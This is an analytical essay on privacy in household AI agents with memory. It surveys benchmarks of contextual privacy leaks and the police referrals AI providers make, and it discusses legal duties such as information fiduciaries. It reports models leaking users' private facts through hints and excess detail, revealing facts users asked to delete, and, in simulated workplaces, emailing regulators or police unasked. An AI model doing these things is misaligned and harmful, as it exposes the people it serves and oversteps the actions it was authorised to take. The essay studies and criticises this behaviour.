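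When she asks for the letter, the software adds stored memories to her request. Some systems add only the entries that seem relevant, while others add them all. Either way, the model receives one text in which the antidepressant appears beside Anita's address and the train times. The text may not record that Priya mentioned the drug while asking for medical advice. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that a system should keep and enforce the conditions under which information was shared, because a search for relevant facts ignores them.

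The model then writes the letter, and giving a reason for the late breakfast makes the letter more considerate. The same thing could happen when the model fills in a form or answers Priya's husband. Patmore's rule for waiting at table left such decisions to the mistress. An agent that shows Priya each email before sending it, as Muse is meant to, restores some of this protection if she reads the whole draft.

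An agent can also pick up secrets that nobody told it. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) hides private facts in files with dull names, such as a half-finished loan application saved as "form.txt", that an agent might open while working on something else. It checks separately whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact enters the user's own memory store, and whether it enters another user's. A leak into another user's store could go unnoticed for months, until a question brings it up.

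### Small chances add up

Researchers have run tests of this kind since 2023, when one called ConfAIde found that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time. Early tests usually gave a model one secret to protect. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) instead gave models the sort of file an assistant might build up over years. Each of its ten invented users had about 147 facts on record, covering health, money, relationships and legal trouble. The models wrote around 46 kinds of message for each user, to recipients such as a landlord, a loan officer and an emergency room.

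GPT-5 judged which facts belonged in which message, taking the viewpoints of someone who guards privacy closely, someone who weighs it against convenience and someone who hardly worries about it. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed, so the violations they counted were fairly flagrant. One message to a landlord mentioned the suspension of the tenant's nursing licence, and one to an employer included the court's file number for a divorce.

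| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they did not belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column shows the share of facts that appeared at least once in an unsuitable message over five attempts at each task, not the share of messages that contained a leak. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 per cent of the facts after a single task and 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks. Five attempts at each task brought the figure to 25.1 per cent.

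If each message an agent sends has a chance *p* of revealing a fact, and the messages are independent, the chance that the fact has come out after *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per message, this reaches 63 per cent after 100 messages, which an agent sending three messages a day would reach in about five weeks. A housemaid who was discreet 99 times out of 100 would also have revealed most things eventually, but she had fewer chances to do so because she did not write the family's letters.

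The models often shared information on the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a college's financial aid office 82 per cent of the financial facts it needed and 14 per cent of those it did not need. The employer in the divorce example might reasonably have needed to know about the divorce, but not the file number.

### Hints instead of statements

The models in that table are now old, and newer ones are much better at leaving out the secret itself. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in October 2026 on routine jobs such as booking a hotel or choosing a meal for a company dinner. The model's memory of each invented user contained three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The job never required the model to act on that fact. A second AI model then played the recipient, read only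 the request and the reply, and guessed what the user might be keeping private.

| Model | States the secret, ordinary instructions | States the secret, told to protect privacy | Recipient can infer it, told to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
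| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

In these figures, a case counts as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, so a single reply would leak less often than the table suggests. The recipient had three guesses, and the researchers subtracted the cases in which it guessed correctly when the memory did not contain the sensitive records.

A short instruction therefore greatly reduced plain statements but reduced hints much less. A model that never mentioned diabetes still sent the travel coordinator a request for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. For a pregnant user, the clues included requests for pasteurised food and an aisle seat. Haywood had warned maids about guesswork based on this kind of clue.

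People could disagree about whether every such hint is a violation. A diabetic traveller might be glad of the refrigerator and not mind if a hotel clerk guessed why she needed it. She would probably mind more if a colleague who arranged travel for the whole office guessed. Huang and colleagues count both as leaks because the user never chose to reveal the condition. They suggest that the agent simply ask whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medicine.

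The instruction to protect privacy barely reduced usefulness. GPT-6.1 Sol met all of the user's stated needs in 95.1 per cent of cases without it and 94.8 per cent with it. A year earlier, Mireshghallah and colleagues had found a worse trade-off, because cautious instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts along with private ones. The two tests measure usefulness differently, so the models may have improved less than this comparison suggests.

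### A harder test

The same models do far worse when a task pushes them to be thorough. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that involved reading and writing in applications such as email, calendars and documents. The instructions never asked for private information, but the researchers had tuned them to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without any other document.

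In a single run, Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4 per cent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and it included a sensitive record from the candidate's background check.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with the 94.4 per cent result, is also the one that never stated the secret in the hotel and dinner bookings when told to protect privacy. The tests differ in several ways. Guo and colleagues' tasks each contained about three protected facts, and the agents had to find their material among documents that mixed private facts with useful ones. A household agent faces both kinds of task. "Book us a table" resembles the easier test, and "Send my sister everything she needs to look after the children next week" resembles the harder one.

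On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17.1 per cent of cases, but booking details in 76.5 per cent and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent. Leak rates were highest when the information came from the calendar and when it was sent to WhatsApp. This is bad for families, because an affair or a pregnancy is much more likely to be revealed by a booking than by a card number, and many relatives make their plans in a WhatsApp group.

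### When the agent joins the pieces

Haywood warned about an outsider combining pieces of information. An agent with a long memory can also combine them, and then write down the result. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks the agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, she mentions the code she used to book it. Later the agent finds a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When she asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may put the clinic, the counselling and the date at the top. If the list goes into an app that her family shares, everyone at home can read it.

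None of the three facts would have looked sensitive when the agent stored it, so a filter that checked each new memory for secrets would have let them all through. Deleting the memories after somebody had read the list would not help either.

Yang and colleagues built 288 cases like this, in which the full history revealed a secret but no single conversation did. They tested six memory systems and told the model not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. The model stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts for 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. When it received the whole history instead of selected memories, the figure rose to 22.9 per cent. Without any history, it never stated the secret.

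These results come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that completed about a fifth of the tasks at best. A stronger model might be better at withholding the secret, but it would also be better at working it out. The memory systems matter whichever model uses them. In a separate test, the researchers removed the clues linking the records but left the sensitive details in place, and this could change whether the model stated the secret. A family that wants to limit the risk should therefore consider which records an agent can connect, as well as what each one contains.

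KC and colleagues call the wider problem compositional privacy harm. They define it as a chain of steps that are each lawful on their own and necessary to the result. Together, the steps must move information out of the setting where someone shared it, against that setting's norms, and have a real effect on the person. In their everyday example, a friend mentions in passing at dinner something that someone told them in confidence, and another guest repeats it to that person's employer.

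One AI example concerns a cancer survivor whose country lets her leave an old diagnosis off an insurance application. She tells a chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return, and the same chatbot later helps her fill in the insurer's form. Its draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. She had switched on the chatbot's memory and submitted the form herself, and the insurer never saw her conversations. An inspector who checked the chatbot and the insurer separately would find nothing wrong with either.

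### One memory, several people

The leaks described so far went from one user to people outside the conversation. In a family, the person asking the assistant is often the one who should not know. At least one recent test, *GateMem* (2026), includes households. It simulates assistants whose memory many people write to and query. Its 23 household episodes each involve about ten people and run for more than 200 turns. The people state facts, change their minds about who may know them, sometimes ask the assistant to forget something, and periodically ask it questions.

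Given the whole history, GPT-5.4 answered 73 per cent of the legitimate household questions correctly. It mishandled 16.8 per cent of the questions from people who should not have had the information, either by leaking it or by failing to refuse properly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 85 per cent of the legitimate questions correctly and mishandled a similar 17.9 per cent of the others. Many of these other questions deliberately probed for secrets, as a suspicious spouse might, so the rates would probably differ in a family that asks only about everyday matters such as dinner.

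The subtler failures came from answers that looked like refusals. In one medical episode, a relative asked whether a patient's file was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. One system gave an answer it classed as censored, but that answer confirmed that the patient was "related to an STI chart". Not answering at all would have been safer.

The assistants also sometimes revealed facts that someone had asked them to delete. GPT-5.4 failed 11.4 per cent of the household tests that tried to recover a deleted fact, compared with 2.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even a yes-or-no question can expose a deleted fact if the assistant confirms it.

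Filtering the memories by who is asking, before the model sees them, helped GPT-5.4 only slightly in the household episodes. A method that searched the memory with access rules attached reduced violations to 14.7 per cent, but useful answers fell to 39 per cent, partly because the search missed facts the model needed. The test also told the assistant who was speaking, whereas a smart speaker in a real kitchen would first have to tell a mother's voice from her daughter's.

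Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in workplaces in *PiSAs*, using 265 scenarios in which colleagues share a system of agents. They labelled separately whether a task needed a fact and whether each person was entitled to it. To schedule a meeting, for instance, an agent needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she is at the doctor's. Adding memory helped the agents keep irrelevant private facts out of their work, but they also leaked more information to the wrong colleagues. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on who could see what only 80.6 per cent of the time. A family in the middle of a separation would probably agree less often.

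Group chats add another complication, because one message reaches everyone. *MuPPET* (2026) tests an assistant that holds its owner's private memories while it talks with several other people in the same conversation. An answer that suits the owner's brother may not suit the owner's husband, who is also reading it.

### What people want from an agent that remembers

People judge these flows by where the information goes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, surveyed 412 users of smart-home assistants in China and interviewed 40 of them. Users' sense of risk rose sharply when data left the home network and again when it passed from the provider to other companies. Promises to anonymize the data did little to reassure users about other companies, largely because users did not believe the promises. The study covered the main user's own data, so it does not show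 how a wife feels about her husband's access to the speaker.

The 12 disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed also thought about who would receive what they said, and they distinguished the assistant from the company behind it. They found the assistant easier to talk to than a person because it seemed patient and did not judge them, but a worse confidant because the company kept the data. Whether they told an AI more or less than they told people depended on whether they were thinking about the assistant or the company.

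A 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, found a similar divide. Sixty per cent of respondents would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents aloud if the AI did not save or share the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would prefer an AI if a technology company received the images.

Many of the interviewees asked for what they needed without naming their disability, such as a description of a picture "the way you'd tell a blind person". This keeps a diagnosis out of the conversation, but the need can still reveal the disability, as the request for a refrigerator did. When assistants remembered earlier conversations, people didn't have to explain themselves repeatedly. But assistants also brought up people's disabilities where they weren't relevant, as when one put a stored fact about the interviewer's typing speed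 into unrelated emails.

They wanted to control where the assistant could use a fact, who could see it and how long it was kept, and to know where the assistant had got it. Eight of them discussed a switch for each remark, and four of those eight rejected it. Such a switch would also have been little use to Priya, because she had no reason at midnight to think about a letter to Anita.

Asking people directly about these concerns can easily underestimate them. The older people Cuadra and colleagues interviewed showed little worry at first, but they raised more specific objections once the researchers gave them cards describing what their own devices did with information. They had also found it hard to tell the speaker's own functions from other companies' apps.

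### Instructions, training and past choices

Providers tell their models to respect privacy. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, told them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available online. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh against others. It also asks Claude to care about both the people it talks to and the people its actions affect, who would include an absent relative.

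A rule about refusing requests does not cover most casual disclosures, because nobody requests them, as in Anita's case. The broader duty to consider the people affected does cover her letter, but the model has to notice that a kind explanation can also reveal something private. Training can make this harder. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that further training for helpfulness can lead a model to volunteer stored facts, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a discreet model for its own product should therefore retest the model's discretion.

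General rules also miss the differences between users. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) propose in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* that an agent reason from its user's past choices. If a user once let the agent give a bank her full social security number to open an account, the agent can infer that she would let the same bank have part of the number for the same purpose. It can't infer from her sharing part of the number that she would share all of it. When no earlier choice settles the matter, the agent asks her.

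In tests on data about smart homes and education, the method's error in recognising what the user would approve was up to 40.6 per cent lower than when a model was simply shown the past choices, and it still worked with as few as 20 past choices. Its weakness for a household is that it learns from one person's choices about that person's own data. Priya's husband may be happy to share his medical appointments, but that is no evidence that she would share hers. If his agent is unsure whether to reveal something about her, it will ask him rather than her.

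### Separate memories under one roof

Current products mainly keep family members' information separate by account, so a husband's agent on Dots or Muse cannot directly access what his wife has told hers. A household that shares one Alexa account lacks even that separation.

*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) found that families preferred several agents with different caregiving roles to a single agent in charge of safety. Its proposed design gives each agent a separate memory and lets the agents share information selectively, with consent obtained in conversation. A teenager could then talk to one agent without everything she says reaching the agent her parents use. This would protect her from casual disclosure, but somebody would have to decide in advance what her parents should hear.

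*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the field, describes other tools. A system can keep private and shared memories apart, remove sensitive details before saving anything, ignore bystanders' voices and check who is asking before it answers. Developers have built versions of all of these. But the review found that nobody had tested permission limits and similar controls against one of the most likely leaks, in which an owner's private information enters a conversation between different people's agents.

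*Your Home Remembers* (2026) presents a research prototype that records household conversations and later answers questions about them. It shows when it is recording and lets people stop it, delete recordings and check the source of an answer. Its developers leave separate permissions for each resident and speaker verification to future versions. Until it has them, one resident could ask it what another said in the kitchen that morning.

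Separate accounts would keep Priya's husband from asking her agent about the antidepressant, but her agent could still mention it in a message to him or in the family calendar that both their agents read.

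## Should an AI agent ever report a family matter unasked?

AI companies already report some users to the police without waiting for a court order. OpenAI did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Its staff make these decisions, and its models are not supposed to contact the police themselves. There is a good case for an agent to warn a person in danger unasked. Telling anyone else is much harder to justify, because most alarms would probably be false, and a relative who is told about a real danger may be the person causing it.

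Suppose a woman tells her agent that her husband has threatened to kill her. The agent could give her a helpline number, message her sister, alert the provider's staff or call the police. Giving her the number reveals nothing to anyone else, but the other three would take away her control over who knows. If the husband had instead made the threat to his own agent, even warning her would break his confidence, though it might save her life.

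### How a conversation reaches a parent or the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software scans conversations for signs of violence and trained reviewers read what it flags in context. Serious cases are investigated further. If staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy similarly allows disclosures "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but does not require them to, so each company largely sets its own threshold.

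OpenAI treats self-harm differently. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported that in 2025 the company said it did not automatically refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Teenagers became a partial exception when parental controls came out that September. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that the company might call the police if a child was in danger and it could not reach the parents.

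American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse images they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews the reports and sends them on to the police. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, although the company notes that several reports can concern the same user or image.

Parents who link their OpenAI account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified these parents when it closes the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

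OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that adults can choose. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the exchange, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact is told only that suicide came up in a concerning way and receives no transcript. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no reviewer reads the conversation for this purpose, nor is the contact notified, unless ChatGPT has first warned the user.

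The trusted contact is a better model for families than the parental alert because the person at risk chooses who is notified and is warned first. But it covers only suicide, so a woman afraid of her husband could not use it to alert her sister to his threats. A controlling husband might also insist that she name him as her contact.

### Alerts that did not come

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates children's media, tested the parental alerts in the summer of 2026. Its testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that none of these conversations produced an alert.

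Four alerts arrived in separate tests that ran for weeks and included hundreds of messages about crises. Two came within an hour of testing on the topic, but the other two came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. None of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation. In the organisation's earlier tests, some mental health apps for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

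Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a conversation is. OpenAI's explanation is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain some of the failures, but several of the accounts that sent no alert had been linked for longer. Either way, a parent who had just set up the alerts could not rely on them that evening.

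In the best-known failure to report, OpenAI did not tell the police about a user whose account it had banned. Eight months after the ban, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, about a dozen employees had reviewed her account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

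OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". She said that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it discovered it now. OpenAI found a second account belonging to the killer only after her name became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The German broadcaster DW reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

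No one can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the killings the following February. But the company's software had detected the account, and some employees were worried enough to suggest calling the police. The failure was in deciding how much danger justified a report, which better detection would not have fixed.

### Reports that led to an arrest

A Florida case shows what a report can achieve. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and over two months his messages turned into plans to kill his former girlfriend. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the case, he meant to wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

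After a Florida man described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the messages to the local sheriff. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a *USA Today* report, says that officers then checked that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages from him, so the police did not have to rely on the chats alone. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

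A Brazilian case is harder to judge. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer on 19 June after OpenAI reported his messages to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. Investigators believed he intended to do it by the 20th. They found a rope with a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at his house, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian republication of a BBC report. The head of the state's cybercrime police said everything OpenAI reported had proved true. But the farmer denies he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and had still not been charged in September.

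His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed and not ChatGPT's replies, as Rijo notes. The Florida police also lacked the replies. A reply can change what a message means. For example, "I would use a knife" could be a plan or an answer to a question about a story. Specialists interviewed for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the importance of reading whole conversations.

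Photo scanning has produced a clear example of a mistaken report. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed an infection on his toddler's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police obtained a warrant to search his data. They concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, *The New York Times* reported in 2022. The pictures did show a naked child, but the report was mistaken about why the father had taken them, which is the kind of fact that families know and outsiders often don't.

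### If the agent could make the call itself

A household agent that can send email could report a crime without anyone reviewing the report first. Developers have tested for this in simulated workplaces, where some models that had an email tool and instructions to act boldly wrote to regulators, police or journalists about apparent fraud without being asked. Their behaviour depended heavily on the instructions. Most of these tests involved companies, and the researchers had planted clear documentary evidence, which is much easier to interpret than a threat shouted in a kitchen.

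Developers' rules discourage such reports. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now, because its judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no established way to handle reports from an AI. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

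In 1765 the maid Hester Bowes reported a violent husband to a magistrate, which an agent that followed these rules could not do. But Bowes had seen his pistols, and an agent that knows only what somebody typed has much less evidence.

The rules also do not protect an agent's user from being reported, because the company's monitoring is separate from the model. In September 2026 a Florida woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them and deputies arrested her. She said afterwards that she used AI like a "diary", according to Constantin. People who confide in an agent need to know that its provider might report them.

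### The argument from teachers and doctors

Every American state requires certain professionals, usually including teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. They do not have to prove it. A teacher who sees unexplained bruises reports her suspicion, and a child protection agency investigates. The law overrides confidentiality because a small child cannot ask for help and the adults at home may be hiding the abuse.

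Therapists can also have a duty to protect people outside the family. In 1969 a patient in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her.

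The best argument for extending legal reporting duties to AI agents is that an agent may be the only outsider who knows about the abuse. A baby has no teacher to notice it, and a violent father can keep a bruised child away from the doctor. Captain Prescott's wife suffered nearly four years of beatings before servants' evidence helped her get a separation. Unlike some of those servants, an agent would not stay silent out of fear for its life or job. A legal duty would also replace the thresholds companies set for themselves with one the public could debate and courts could enforce.

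But a teacher sees the child every day. She can ask how he got the bruise, watch his face when he answers and consult a colleague. Even so, American agencies do not substantiate most of the reports they investigate, sometimes because nothing happened and sometimes because they cannot find enough evidence. An agent usually knows less than a teacher about what it has heard, and the same threshold for reporting would apply in millions of homes.

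A duty to report could also discourage people from seeking help. A father frightened by his own urge to shake a crying baby might confide in an agent, which could tell him to put the baby down safely and call someone. If he expects the agent to report him, he may say nothing. 虎嗅网 similarly describes users who censor themselves because they know the company is watching. Edelson notes that OpenAI warned after Tumbler Ridge that reporting too readily could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

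A police visit can be fatal. In 2025 officers shot dead a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who had become attached to a ChatGPT persona, according to the OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025). No AI alert is known to have prompted that visit, but alerts would send police to more people in the same condition. Critics quoted in Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* also fear "swatting", in which a false report brings armed police to an innocent person's home. A spouse in a custody dispute who knew the other's password could type threats into that account to bring the police.

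Reporting is most dangerous when the abuser controls the account. In Common Sense Media's tests, one fictional teenager, 14-year-old Amara, had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father. Her script included "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." A parental alert would have gone to him. None was sent, and for a real girl in her position that failure might have been safer. A husband who pays for his wife's agent could also read its warning that it was about to notify someone, and he might act before help arrived.

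### What 99,900 false alarms would mean

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 10 million households have an agent, and someone is in danger in 1 of every 1,000 of them. The agents detect 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and wrongly raise an alarm in 1 per cent of the safe households.

If 10,000 of 10 million households are in danger and the agents detect 9,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent among the 9,990,000 safe households adds 99,900 false alarms. Only about one in twelve of the 108,900 alarms (8.3 per cent) is then true. In general, the share of alarms that are true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of households in danger, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

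| Act | What would happen if every alarm led to it |
|---|---|
| Speaking to the person at risk | 99,900 safe households would receive an unnecessary question or helpline number |
| Alerting another family member | 99,900 relatives would worry about nothing, and if one in ten true alerts reached the abuser, 900 people could be in greater danger |
| Alerting the provider's staff | At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 18,150 hours, and strangers would read about private life in 99,900 safe homes |
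| Contacting the authorities | Police or social workers would visit 11 safe households for every one in danger |

An agent can therefore speak to the person at risk even when its evidence is fairly weak. It must still be careful, because a helpline number on a shared screen could expose a frightened wife. The agent should use a channel only she can see, and ask whether it is safe to talk before saying more.

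Even an accurate alarm does harm if it goes to the wrong person, and an AI agent may not know which relative is safe to alert. The agent should tell the person at risk before it alerts anyone else, and alert only someone she has chosen. For a young child who cannot choose, a trained reviewer would be a safer first recipient than whichever parent set up the account.

Sending every alarm to the provider's staff would take about ten full-time reviewers a year, which a large company could easily afford. The loss of privacy is a greater concern, so the reviewers should see only the relevant part of a conversation, including the agent's replies. The number of households falsely flagged would also depend on how often the agents checked. If the 1 per cent false-alarm rate applied to every month and false alarms fell at random, about 1.1 million safe households would have at least one within a year.

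No agent with these error rates should contact the authorities directly. Reviewers would help, but perhaps less than expected. If they correctly passed on 90 per cent of the true alarms and wrongly passed on 5 per cent of the false ones, they would refer 8,100 households in danger and 4,995 safe ones, so more than a third of the visits would still be mistakes. For nine in ten referrals to be right, the reviewers could pass on at most 900 of the 99,900 false alarms, and they would be reading the same words that triggered those alarms.

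The result also depends on how common the danger is. A rate of one in 1,000 is plausible for some risks. OpenAI said in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide, a figure repeated in *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. A planned murder is far rarer. If only 1 household in 10,000 were in danger, with the same error rates, one alarm in 112 would be true.

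OpenAI's actual threshold for telling the police seems very high. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every five million of them. This spares many innocent people a police visit, but it probably also misses people in danger. OpenAI has promised its first safety report for early 2027, though Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing even the number of referrals in each country. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many referrals were mistaken and how many violent users the company had seen but not reported.

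## Which proposed rules for AI discretion fit the record?

No single proposal covers every situation in which servants disclosed family matters. A legal privilege would apply only in court. Fiduciary and loyalty duties mainly limit what a company does with its customers' information, so they give little guidance when two customers are married to each other. Keeping each spouse's confidences from the other would help most at home, as long as a court could still obtain them. Deleting records quickly would limit how much a court could learn, but it could also erase evidence that a beaten spouse needs.

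### One agent and three secrets

Suppose Claire and Martin share an agent that reads both their inboxes and listens in the kitchen. Martin has a savings account that Claire doesn't know about, and the agent files the statements. Claire has booked a counselling appointment for Thursday at six without telling Martin. On 3 March the agent recorded a thud and Claire telling Martin not to push her. That night Claire asked the agent whether a shove counted as abuse. The next day Martin told it he had pushed his wife and asked how to control his temper.

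Each spouse then asks the agent what the other is hiding. A friend's assistant, planning a holiday for both couples, asks when Claire and Martin are free and what they can spend. Finally, Claire files for divorce and the court orders the couple to produce the agent's records. The proposals would have the agent respond as follows:

| Proposal | A spouse asks | The friend's assistant asks | A court orders disclosure |
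|---|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege for conversations with AI | No rule | No rule | Withhold requests for professional advice and produce the rest |
| Fiduciary duty or duty of loyalty on the provider | No clear rule, since the provider owes the duty to both | Give only what the holiday plan needs | Produce the records |
| Separate confidences for each spouse | Keep each spouse's secrets from the other | Give only what the spouse concerned allows | Produce the records |
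| Aretha, a voice assistant designed to show respect | Follow rules that the household has negotiated, in a planned version | Block data going to certain companies, but not a revealing sentence | No rule |
| Short retention | Answer from whatever is left | Answer from whatever is left | Produce whatever is left |
| Storage in the home | No rule | No rule | Produce the records, which the couple hold instead of the provider |

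### Duties on the company

The American law professor Jack Balkin argues in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the law should treat companies that collect people's data as "information fiduciaries", because people depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them. Like doctors and lawyers, the companies would owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and these duties would follow the data to any other company that received it. In a 2014 post on his blog, Balkinization, he had already suggested that a fiduciary company would have to watch for conflicts of interest and might have to tell customers how it used their information.

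Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, want digital companies to owe their customers a duty of loyalty. They have named discretion as one of four foundations of trust, along with honesty, protection against outsiders and loyalty. Their *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) distinguishes loyalty as obedience from loyalty to someone's best interests. A lawyer must largely follow a client's wishes, even mistaken ones, while a trustee looking after a teenage orphan's money can refuse to spend it on sports cars. They prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty because most customers know far too little to give digital companies good instructions. Under their rule, a company could not design tools or process data in ways that conflict with its customers' best interests.

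The duty would arise when a company invites a person's trust and controls their data and online experience, and the person exposes vulnerabilities in return. These conditions hold for Claire even if Martin pays for the subscription. That would improve on the position of many servants, whose wages came from the husband. A nanny whose voice the kitchen microphone picks up has a weaker claim, since she may never have chosen to trust the company.

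Both duties would stop the provider from using Martin's savings to work out how much it could charge him. But neither duty settles what the agent should tell Claire about the savings. Suppose Martin asks it to keep his transfers small enough that she won't notice. An obedient agent would help him, and an agent loyal only to Claire would warn her. A lawyer normally cannot act for both sides in a divorce, and a provider bound by a similar rule would neither reveal the account nor help to hide it.

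Richards and Hartzog expect critics to object that a duty of loyalty would create conflicting duties. For a married couple, the best reply comes from trust law, which requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially. This rule works for the savings and the counselling but badly for the shove, because an agent that gave Claire safety advice and then, to be impartial, offered to tell Martin about it would put her in danger.

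Khan and Pozen raise a broader objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their view that Balkin's model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and would do even that only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders or the basic principles of fiduciary law. One can reply that directors must already obey laws that reduce profits, and that a company can run a hospital for its shareholders while its doctors owe duties to their patients. The "small fraction" objection is harder to answer here, because most of what Claire has to fear comes from Martin.

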